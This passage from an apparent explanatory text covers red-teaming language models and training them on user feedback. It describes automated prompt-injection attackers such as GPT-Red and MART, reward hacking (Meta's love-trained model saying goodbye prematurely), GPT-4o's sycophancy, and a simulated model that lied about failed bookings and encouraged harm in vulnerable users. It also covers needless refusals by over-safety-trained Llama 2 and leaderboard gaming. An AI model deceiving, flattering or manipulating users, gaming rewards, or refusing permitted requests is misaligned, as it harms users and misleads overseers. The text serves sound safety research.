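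The red team played two kinds of attacker. A "low-skilled adversary" simply asks for harmful content, and an "intermediate adversary" tries to get around the model's training by disguising the request in known ways. The team tested both in single prompts and in longer conversations. Software called PyRIT generated and scored many of the attacks, and people checked the scores. The red team took its harm categories from Microsoft's company-wide standard, and these did not always match the categories in the training data. The mismatch probably made it easier to find harms that the training data had left out.

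After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful answers on average to a set of the red team's prompts. Fluent speakers tested a later Microsoft model, Phi-3.5-MoE, in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. It withstood well-known attacks but still produced harmful content during extended role-play in all four languages.

Microsoft kept using the method. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a two-week exercise in which the same red team found several risky behaviours that Microsoft addressed with more safety training.

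### MART: a model that writes the attacks

Hiring hundreds of people to write attacks is expensive and takes months. In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (November 2023) tested a way for Meta to automate most of this work. They started with a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had learned to follow instructions but had little safety training. One copy became the attacker and another the target.

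People first wrote about 2,400 attack prompts, and roughly 1,700 of them went into training. In each round, the attacker wrote new prompts similar to earlier ones, and the target answered them. Llama 2's two reward models then scored every answer for safety and helpfulness. If the safety score was low, the attack had worked, and the prompt became training data for the attacker. If both scores were high, the prompt and answer became training data for the target.

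Ge and colleagues left safe but unhelpful answers out of the training data. One prompt asserted that everyone in San Francisco is on hard drugs and asked for a tweet saying so about a particular person. The target's bare refusal was excluded because it scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness. Another prompt asked what someone who wanted to avoid paying tax should ask an accountant. The target warned that this is illegal and listed questions about lawful ways to pay less. That answer scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness, so it was included.

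The target learned mainly from attacks it had already resisted, because only its own good answers became training data. The first round produced too few good answers, so Ge and colleagues got more by adding a safety instruction to the prompts.

The table gives the violation rate after each round, as judged by the safety reward model.

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
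| Human-written attacks kept out of training | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's public set of attacks | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's newest prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

On the human-written attacks, the violation rate measured by the reward model fell by 84.7%. The same reward model had selected the training data, so the target model may partly have learned to score well on it. Human raters judged the same models and found a smaller fall of about 54%, from 17.2% to 8.0%. On Anthropic's prompts, which came from a different source, they found a fall of about 60%, from 12.1% to 4.9%. The improvement was therefore real and carried over to unfamiliar prompts, but the reward model's scores overstated it.

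In the second round, the attacker improved as fast as the target and succeeded slightly more often than before. By the fourth, it succeeded only about 10% of the time, as the last row of the table shows, and the process stopped because there were too few successful attacks for another round. Ge and colleagues suggested that further progress would need human red-teamers or other kinds of attack. Between the first and fourth rounds, helpfulness also fell by 3% to 4% on Meta's own test prompts, though it barely changed on a public set.

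### Automated attackers in 2026

OpenAI has since taken this idea much further by training an attacking model with about as much computation as it spends on reinforcement learning for a flagship model (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). It then used the attacking model to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 is closed, but a lab that publishes weights could use the same method.

GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Its training starts with an ordinary task for an agent, called the defender, such as finding a document. GPT-Red may change one piece of outside content that the defender will see, and it can test drafts on the defender before choosing a final version. It earns a reward if the defender carries out the hidden instruction. The defender earns a reward for ignoring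 the instruction and finishing the user's task, so it can't succeed by refusing everything.

An attacker model can also hack its reward, for example by changing something a real attacker could never reach, or by asking the defender to translate harmful text already in the prompt. OpenAI uses programs and judge models to reject such attacks. It also trains GPT-Red against many defenders at once, because in early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack.

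GPT-Red found more working attacks on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest than human red-teamers had. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia's researchers trained a much smaller attacker, with 8 billion parameters. They gave it goals in plain language and had another model write a marking guide for each one. Training improved its attacks both on goals it had practised and on goals it had never seen.

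### What people and models each find

An attacking model can try far more prompts than a person and adapt them to a particular target. But it pursues only the goals its developers set, and it learns only from successes its judge detects. Padmakumar and colleagues point out that judges built to detect offensive or criminal content will miss many harms that matter for agents, such as leaking data. An attacker that learns from such a judge might even produce only profanity. Wallace and colleagues accept that people may still find new scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red never tries.

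People can also judge things that are hard to define in a rubric. Microsoft's red team asked when Phi-3 might make users uncomfortable and whether users were likely to trust it. For Llama 3, Meta worked with content specialists who considered differences between national markets, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta's red team also found that the model was easier to mislead in languages with little safety data.

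Staff can contribute in their own language and are often willing to persist. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 224 Korean prompts that the developers of A.X K2, a Korean model, collected from their own annotators and an in-house red-teaming event. Of these, 78% were conversations that built up to a harmful request, one of which took 78 messages. The model complied more often when it reasoned at length before answering, and the developers are still working on this weakness in post-training. Not all other models showed this effect, so a lab has to test its own model in each mode.

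Reflection combines all of these groups. Two contracting firms, Handshake and Mercor, supplied 1,500 hours of red-teaming, and Reflection used failures from earlier rounds in training. Its own staff made more than 2,000 attempts over 96 hours, using 19 families of attack. Reflection also used models as attackers to widen the search in some categories, and its safety team manually reviewed the failures those models found.

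Even a mixed red team has blind spots, so it may find no problems in a model that has them. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) studied practitioners and found that they often treat risk as generic and neglect who will use the model and who might be hurt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds they run and whether the model has tools.

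### Testing agents that use tools

Unlike a chatbot, an agent can take harmful actions, such as deleting files or sending someone's data to a stranger, so the red team has to examine its actions as well as its answers. Meta found that when a user asked early checkpoints of Llama 3 to use several tools at once, the model could carry out every use even if one was harmful.

Some failures are too rare for labs to collect easily from ordinary use. *StepSafe* (2026) describes training data for recognising when an agent's behaviour becomes unsafe. Red-teaming added 512 unsafe sequences of actions, mostly of kinds that seldom appeared in recordings of agents. This more than tripled the share of cases in the data in which an agent mishandled an incident.

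The way a lab tests an agent also affects how safe it looks. Reflection placed 13 open-weight models at a fixed point in a task where the next step would be harmful. Eight of them, including Beam, never took it. Reflection then had another model play a malicious user who started with a legitimate request and kept adjusting the approach for up to 15 turns. The same eight models went along with the harmful goal in 4.4% to 37.0% of cases (14.5% for Beam). The marking was strict, since one step towards the goal could count as a failure even if the model refused later. Still, a lab that used only the fixed test would have seen nothing to fix in these eight models.

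### When the model learns the cases and not the principle

A model that refuses after retraining may have learned why the request was harmful or only how to recognise that one attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that models trained to refuse a direct request may still comply when someone rephrases it or splits it into steps.

Ge and colleagues saw something similar when they tried a different source of attacks for MART. An algorithm chose strings of odd, ungrammatical text to add to harmful requests. These attacks were the most effective in the first round, but much less effective once the target had trained on them. That training did little to protect the target against attacks in ordinary language, which suggests that it had mostly learned to recognize the strange text.

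The usual remedy is to test the model on attacks that the lab keeps out of training. This works only if the held-out attacks are different enough from the ones used in training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each type of task, and the whole area of agentic coding. By the end of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between about 50% and 89% of the attacks in these held-out sets. It resisted every attack in a fixed set that people had written in 2025, so that set alone would not have revealed the model's remaining weaknesses.

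*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) states that a held-out test should involve the same underlying weakness as the training set, but in a new scenario, subject area or format. For example, researchers who reduce prompt injection in one format can test the result in an agent with tools. If the test involved a different weakness, a poor score would not show whether the fix had failed to generalise. The paper also uses an open-ended audit, in which a model invents new scenarios as it goes.

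### When the test leaks into the training

Labs use red-team prompts for both training and testing, which can inflate their results, as the question banks in China's standard can. Meta reported that each new version of Llama 2 resisted, on average, 90% of the attacks that had worked in earlier exercises. But data from those exercises had gone into training, so the figure partly measures memorization. The fall in successful attacks per hour is better evidence because people had to write new prompts. Phi-3's 75% drop has a similar problem, since Microsoft measured it on the red team's prompts after building training data around the team's findings.

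Tests can also leak into training less directly. Beam refused or safely redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in Reflection's own test, the best result among the open-weight models compared. Reflection got the human-written test conversations from three firms, two of which, Handshake and Mercor, also did the red-teaming that fed into training. Reflection also used the test to guide Beam's development, and its training judge marked answers by nearly the same rules. Beam's lead is probably smaller than it looks, because its training prepared it for this kind of test and its competitors' training did not. This doesn't mean that Beam trained on the test itself.

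### When refusals spread

Successful attacks are nearly all harmful requests, so the training examples made from them nearly all show refusals. A model trained on them may start to refuse legitimate requests too, such as those from a security officer. After its break-fix rounds, one version of Phi-3 refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts in a public test called XSTest, but also 26.4% of the safe ones.

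Labs try to keep models from refusing harmless requests by adding harmless prompts that resemble the attacks to the training data, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3 with WildJailbreak. *StepSafe* pairs every failure found by red-teaming with a harmless counterpart. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which trains an attacker and a defender together, mixes harmful and harmless goals in every batch.

Reflection also used harmless prompts in its reinforcement learning, one for every five harmful ones, but there was still a trade-off. During this stage, the rate at which Beam's safety specialist refused harmful requests rose by 8.3%, while the rate at which it helped with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Reflection then merged the specialist with one it had trained for capability, which undid about half of the safety gain but raised help with harmless requests by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the previous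 stage, the final model refused about 3.5% more harmful requests than it had after supervised fine-tuning and helped with 1.6% fewer harmless ones. Beam still failed to help with 29% of the acceptable borderline prompts in Reflection's test.

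## What happens when a model is trained on users' reactions?

Reflection's searches found needless refusals as well as harmful answers, but only for the prompts that a person or a model tried. Ordinary users send prompts that those searches missed. If a model refuses to write the plumber's payment reminder, or adds two paragraphs of legal advice, the plumber may press the thumbs-down button, ask for another answer, complain in the next message or close the app. A lab that runs a hosted service can record these reactions and train the next model on them.

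Unfortunately, most reactions have more than one possible cause.

| Reaction | What the lab hopes it means | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Heart or thumbs-up | The answer was good | The user felt flattered, or was saying goodbye |
| Thumbs-down | The answer was wrong or useless | The model rightly refused |
| Asking for another answer | The first answer fell short | The user wanted several versions to choose from |
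| Complaint in the next message | The answer had the fault the user describes | The user is mistaken |
| Carrying on the conversation | The answer was engaging | The answer didn't settle the question |
| Coming back another day | The service is useful | Habit |

### From a reaction to a reward

Unlike a paid annotator comparing two answers, a user usually sees only one, follows no guidelines and rarely reacts at all. Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, gave a "love" reaction (a heart emoji) to about 0.1% of the model's messages, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Because users choose whether to react, the data over-represent those who like sending reactions. Most reactions also come before anyone can know how the advice turned out, as when a plumber rates a draft payment reminder before the customer has paid.

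With only one answer per prompt, the lab can't train a reward model to score a chosen answer above a rejected one, as Meta did for Llama 2. It trains a classifier to predict whether the user will react, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[s\log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\big]$$

where $s$ is 1 if the user reacted and 0 if not, and $p$ is the predicted probability of a reaction. If a user sends a heart when $p$ was 0.1, the loss is 2.3. If $p$ was 0.5, the loss is only 0.7. Training therefore raises the prediction for answers that resemble the ones that got hearts, and that prediction can then serve as a reward.

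When people compare two answers to the same prompt, only the answers differ, so it is easier to work out what caused the judgement. A single heart might be for the latest answer, an earlier one or the user's own good news. To test how much pairing matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons, randomly discarded one answer from each pair and trained a reward model on the rest. It was only 3% less accurate at picking preferred answers than one trained on the full pairs. But the labels still came from people who had compared both answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy a lab would lose by relying on a self-selected few who react on impulse.

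### Meta's test of "love" reactions

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with users returning. New users whose share of hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using Meta AI in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. But people who enjoy chatbots may both send more hearts and return more often whatever the model writes, so the correlation is weak evidence that earning more hearts would make users return.

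Meta built the heart predictor by training an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on a million examples from its chatbot. Hearts were so rare that a classifier could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart", so Meta raised their share of the data to 10%. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average score the predictor gave each version's responses to a fixed set of prompts correlated strongly (0.95) with the change in hearts when real users tried that version. But none of those ten versions had been trained against the predictor, so none had learned to exploit its mistakes.

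Meta then used the predictor as a reward to train a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. Three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and love, each scored answers to a separate set of prompts. The model wrote four answers to a prompt, training reinforced the best one, and a penalty limited how far the model drifted during training, as for Llama 2. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the three resulting models, with at least a million prompts for each.

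| Weight on love | Hearts per million answers (approx.) | Helpfulness score | Violation rate | False refusal rate | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

The largest weight increased hearts by 28%, which is only 280 more per million answers. The smaller weight increased them by 9.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million answers. The increases were greatest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

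Helpfulness fell by about 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one. The violation rate rose by more than a percentage point with the smaller weight but no further with the larger one, so some of that change may be noise. Still, there is good reason to expect a rise, because people seldom send a heart to a refusal, even a correct one, and the predictor had learned to give refusals lower scores. A fraudster might also send a heart for a convincing fake bank email. Han and colleagues tried filtering such examples out of the predictor's training data, but this helped only slightly, so they kept them and relied on the safety reward. Each reward model had its own prompts, so a harmful request among the love prompts would apparently have received a love score but no safety score, much like a prompt in the wrong dataset for DeepSeek-R1.

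The "bye" column shows reward hacking. People often send a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The model trained most heavily on love reactions learned to say goodbye at the wrong time. It replied with a goodbye when a user typed gibberish, and did so again when the user typed more. In reply to one greeting, it told the user that it had been nice chatting. Both love-trained models also included about half as many follow-up questions in their replies as the baseline did, so a plumber with a vague request would be less likely to be asked how much the customer owed.

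The predictor was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and Meta's researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. They suggested counting the love score only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the rewards. That would allow a goodbye where the user expects one, but they left this for future work.

### Keeping annotators in charge

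Meta gave users' reactions a smaller role in another product, the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind them, all built from Llama 3.1. Meta aimed to increase engagement, which it measured by how regularly people used the characters and how much active users used them. After the public launch in July 2024, seven of eight new versions raised both measures in week-long tests.

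Meta trained classifiers on five user signals, which were hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user replied within ten minutes. The predictions for thumbs-up and for replying agreed well with the annotators' preferences, yet Nie and colleagues concluded that such predictors were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Their reasons are specific:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
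- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and good wishes are common, which rewards flattery.
- Some activities, such as romantic role-play, draw a different mix of positive and negative reactions from others, such as making images. A predictor can do well by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the answer.
- The predictor relies too much on how satisfied the user already seemed in earlier messages.

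So annotators' preferences supplied the main reward. Meta used the thumbs-up and reply predictions only to help choose which of several candidate answers to put in the supervised fine-tuning data. A biased predictor can still pick some bad examples, but reinforcement learning no longer pushes the model further toward answers the predictor overrates.

Training on annotators' preferences doesn't guarantee good results either. For a test of engagement preferences, Meta had three annotators judge each pair of answers. Trained reward models matched a single annotator's choice only about 60% of the time, hardly better than untrained ones. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, they matched the choice about 71% to 73% of the time. Version 12 of the model failed even though annotators' preferences were its main reward. A reward model trained on conversations from real users gave it a win rate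 of 70.7% over its predecessor, while one trained on internal test chats gave it only 43.7%. Live users chatted about as regularly as before, but 2.9% less. The model had also started using far more emojis. Meta now treats a very high win rate as a warning and tries to keep it below 65%.

Feedback also went out of date quickly in this work. Active users chatted 10.6% more when Meta trained on prompts from the latest model's conversations instead of older ones. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 matched annotators' choices 72.5% of the time on that month's batch and 57.5% on December's. Guessing would score 50%.

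### Learning from what users say next

A complaint contains more information than a thumbs-down. If the plumber replies, "Too harsh, he's a regular customer," the lab learns what was wrong with the reminder and roughly how to fix it.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) presents a method for training on such follow-up messages, together with the user's earlier conversations. The method beat strong baselines in evaluations for individual users, and training on the follow-up messages also improved performance on reasoning tasks. The experiments used a fixed collection of conversations. The researchers expect larger gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own users, but such a model would also be able to influence the feedback it learns from.

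*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) uses a clearer outcome, purchases, as the reward for reinforcement learning. A language model also finds usable instructions in users' replies, such as a request for something cheaper, and a second training method teaches the agent from them. The replies can show why a recommendation did or didn't lead to a purchase. A purchase takes more commitment than tapping a heart, but an agent could still earn the reward by persuading someone to buy something they later regret.

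### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented failure of training on user feedback involved GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI ran in ChatGPT. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of good advice. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

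The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward. OpenAI believes this and other changes, including ones to memory and the freshness of the data, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no results for a model trained without the thumbs data, so it's hard to say how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings.

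Several checks could have caught the sycophancy. Offline test results were mostly good, but none of the tests that OpenAI required before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But this live test counted thumbs-up ratings, which the training had also rewarded, so a model that had learned to please people at the wrong moments would pass.

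Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and launched it. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm by malicious users, whereas many of the people at risk from this model were asking for personal advice in good faith.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the weights had been public, the rollback would not have changed copies that people had already downloaded.

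OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let some users volunteer to try models early, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when the live-test results are good. The last promise is probably the most important, because the company had received a correct warning and overruled it.

### Can a model learn to exploit the users who reward it?

Five months before that update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown a more extreme version of the problem in simulation. The researchers started with a small safety-trained Llama 3 model. In each round, the model talked to users played by other language models, and the researchers sorted its answers into well-rated and badly rated ones and trained it to favour the well-rated ones.

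The trained model told users that a flight booking had succeeded when the booking tool had returned an error, because users who heard about the error gave bad ratings. It encouraged people who said they wanted to use drugs or steal, if they were likely to reward encouragement. When users were unsure about doing something harmful, it left out the drawbacks. It agreed with users' political opinions, even extreme ones.

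Williams and colleagues first simulated only users who would reward this behaviour. They then made just 2% of the users in the therapy-style conversations vulnerable, with background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and behave properly with the other 98%. The effect persisted when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. A lab that tested this model on typical users would have found little wrong with it, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

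The fixes had limited success. Adding ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up as much as 75% of training. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

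The simulated users rated the model far more freely than real users do. If 2% of Meta AI's users were vulnerable and sent hearts as often as everyone else, a million messages would yield about 20 hearts from them. A service with hundreds of millions of users would still collect plenty of examples, but the signal would be much weaker than in the simulation. Some of the simulated conditions are plausible, though. Any user can miss a failed booking they can't see, and the result Williams and colleagues found requires only a few people to reward bad advice.

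Later evidence from real users partly supports this, though the failures were milder. In Meta's experiments, models said goodbye too early and flattery was rewarded, and OpenAI's update encouraged impulsive actions. Neither company reported a model that singled out vulnerable people, but their published results are averages over all users or broad types of conversation, which would hide such behavior. A concurrent study by Wen and others, which Williams and colleagues cite, found that ordinary training on human preferences can teach a model to mislead the people who check its answers to factual and coding questions. Models can therefore learn to exploit paid annotators too, although a model usually has no information about the annotator and can't tailor its approach to one person.

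### Leaderboards and Llama 4

A lab without a popular app can still get ordinary people's judgements from a public leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, LMArena's website, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The votes determine each model's score, and labs can learn from the prompts and votes they receive.

In April 2025, Meta announced its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and reported that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena's leaderboard, putting it second. The version people could download was different. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When LMArena adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the experimental version fell to fifth. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama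 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), although score differences between models were often small.

LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference." Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven quality on services that were still setting the model up. In these replies, neither Meta nor Al-Dahle disputed the main complaint, which was that Meta had advertised one model's score while releasing another. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's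 *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

The experimental model wasn't the only one that Meta had tried. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to Llama 4, and another 16 on its leaderboard for images. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best gains an advantage even if all are equally good, because each score includes some luck:

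$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\beta_k\big]$$

Here $\hat\beta_k$ is the measured score of variant $k$, and $N$ is the number of variants. The highest of 27 scores was probably raised by chance more than most of the others.

The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated testing 10 or 20 variants and found gains of 50 to 100 points. Arena (formerly LMArena) replied that those numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. It put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive. On the usual scale, a model with an 11-point advantage would win 51.6% of contests against an otherwise equal model, and one with a 100-point advantage would win 64%.

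Singh and colleagues also ran a live experiment in which they submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The margins of error overlap in both cases, as Arena pointed out for the identical pair, so the experiment is better evidence that rankings are noisy than of how much a company could gain.

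Arena is right that luck affects a model's score less as votes accumulate. It also argues that helping companies find their best model is good, but "best" here means the model voters prefer after a short exchange, and the experimental Maverick shows what selecting for that preference can produce. Willison objected that Arena's first response didn't address companies testing dozens of models and publishing only the top score.

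Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and fully open-source models another 8.9%. Arena objected that open models received 40.9% and that the 8.9% figure left out open-weight models such as Llama. The paper's estimates for the two groups add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure, so the two sides mostly disagree about what counts as open.

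Training on such data helps a model do well on similar prompts. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model gained little on other tasks. Arena objected that the result doesn't carry over directly to human votes, because ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge. Many of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

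Arena said it would state openly that every company may test several variants. If a company had tested more than ten at once, Arena also planned to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in after release.

### What open-weight labs disclose about their chat logs

DeepSeek says that when it uses what users type in post-training examples, it encrypts and anonymises the text so that nobody can link it to a person, and that users can opt out. It doesn't explain whether it also turns thumbs-up ratings, regenerated answers or complaints into rewards. Users influenced what R1 was trained on, but not what counted as a good answer, because another model judged the answers.

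Meta has disclosed far more about its use of reactions. Han and colleagues worked with de-identified conversations under the platform's terms of service, and Nie and colleagues describe filters that remove identifying details before annotators see a conversation. But both papers concern models that Meta ran in its own apps. They don't show whether hearts or thumbs-up ratings influenced the Llama weights that Meta published.

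### Do reactions expose needless refusals?

The best argument for listening to users is that they run into problems nobody at the lab thought to test. Nie and colleagues noticed from live conversations that their model often answered Hindi speakers in English. After they trained it on examples of this problem, the failure rate on a difficult test fell from 75% to 1.5%.

Needless refusals fell too. Over the 15 versions, the false refusal rate on users' conversations dropped from over 20% to under 5%. On internal test chats, it peaked above 30% and was still around 20% at the end. Users supplied the requests, but the drop can't simply be credited to their reactions, because Meta had asked annotators to mark false refusals in the conversations they reviewed.

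The results were much less encouraging when Meta used heart reactions directly as a reward. The false refusal rate fell from 14.9% to 13.8% when hearts had a small weight, but only to 14.6% when they had a larger one, and violations increased. That makes sense, because a user's reaction is no guide to whether a refusal was needless or correct. A security officer who wants a fake bank email for staff training and a fraudster who wants to send it will both press thumbs-down when the model refuses.

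Reactions are more useful for deciding which conversations an annotator should read. A thumbs-down after a refusal, or three requests in a row for a new answer, can flag a conversation for the annotator, who then reads all of it and applies the policy. A biased signal does less harm there, since at worst it wastes some of the annotator's time or leaves a mistake undiscovered. Labs still won't hear from the security officer who gives up after one refusal without pressing anything, or from the plumber whose invoicing app runs on downloaded weights, unless the plumber complains in public, as many people did about Llama 2's refusals.

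## How much helpfulness is lost to unnecessary refusals?

Models seldom refuse ordinary requests. Even the most cautious version of Llama 2 that Meta tested refused only about one in 2,000. Unnecessary refusals mostly affect people whose acceptable requests resemble harmful ones, such as a security officer who wants a fake bank email for staff training. On tests made up of such requests, several models from 2025 and 2026 still refuse a quarter or more. A lab has to read its false refusal rate together with its violation rate, because whether it refuses too often depends on what the refusals prevent.

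### Counting both kinds of error

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 5,000 are harmful and 20,000 are borderline. Extra safety training cuts the violation rate from 10% to 4%, so the model answers 200 harmful requests instead of 500. It also raises the false refusal rate on borderline prompts from 5% to 15%, so the model wrongly refuses 3,000 of them instead of 1,000.

The lab has prevented 300 harmful answers and added 2,000 needless refusals. If $c_h$ is the average cost of a harmful answer and $c_r$ the average cost of a needless refusal, the training was worthwhile when

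$$300\,c_h > 2000\,c_r$$

which means that a harmful answer has to be at least 6.7 times as bad as a needless refusal. If the 300 answers are mostly crude insults, and the 2,000 refused requests include nurses asking about dangerous doses, the training probably did more harm than good. If even one of the 300 would have helped someone make a biological weapon, 2,000 frustrated users are a small price. An average over all harms hides this difference, so it makes more sense to do the sum separately for fraud, weapons, insults and so on.

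The effect of a refusal also depends on what the person does next. A fraudster or a security officer who gets the email from another model has lost only a few minutes.

The refusal rate also depends on the denominator. If the model refuses no ordinary requests, a lab could truthfully report those 3,000 refusals as 15% of the borderline requests or 0.3% of all the acceptable ones.

A lab that measures only unsafe behaviour or only false refusals can misjudge a model. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), researchers trained a model to refuse harmful political prompts. Unsafe behaviour on broader safety tests fell from 26% to 0.1%, but false refusals on a standard set of safe prompts rose from 2% to 74%. Adding training examples from both sides of the boundary between prompts to refuse and prompts to answer cut needless refusals on held-out prompts from 33% to 4%, while correct refusals fell only from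 92% to 88%.

A model can also refuse more often than another and still give unsafe answers more often. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared models on a Chinese safety benchmark, where Kimi-K2.5 refused 32% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 12%. Leaving out cases that the judges disputed, 28% of Kimi's answers were unsafe, compared with 24% of DeepSeek's. Kimi apparently refused many of the wrong requests.

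### Llama 2's experiment with safety data

Meta measured the trade-off between safety and helpfulness in 2023. As *Llama 2* describes, the company trained six versions of the model on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, the average safety score rose and the least safe answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same, so the safety data didn't seem to make the model less helpful.

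Meta's researchers noticed the unnecessary refusals only when they talked to the models and found some of them oddly cautious. They trained a classifier to detect refusals and ran it on the ordinary helpfulness prompts and on 210 borderline prompts, chosen because they looked harmful but weren't. As the researchers added safety data, false refusals rose from 15% to 27% on the borderline prompts and from 0.006% to 0.05% on the ordinary ones, or from one refusal to eight. Eight refusals among roughly 16,000 prompts are far too few to move the average helpfulness score, which is why it hadn't dropped.

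In the example of a million requests, the same increases would add 2,400 refusals of borderline requests and about 430 of ordinary ones.

Single words triggered many of the mistaken refusals. Llama 2 refused to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, because it mistook the name for a drug. It also wouldn't help someone make a "bomb drink" for a party. One of the ordinary prompts asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. The version trained on all the safety data declined, on the grounds that it would be inappropriate to discuss such opinions in a professional setting.

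Other cases are harder to judge, such as a request for "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. The versions trained on up to 10% of the safety data wrote the jokes, the 25% version objected and then offered a few mild ones, and the 50% version offered only advice about humour. Between the 10% and 100% versions, the safety score rose from 0.18 to 0.93 and the helpfulness score fell from 0.66 to 0.38. People who think insults are the whole point of a roast will see the change only as a loss of helpfulness.

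A refusal also doesn't always replace a good answer. One user asked what "sex in a pan", a layered dessert, tastes like. The version trained on the most safety data lectured the user about consent and hygiene, while the version trained on none wrongly described a spicy Thai fish dish.

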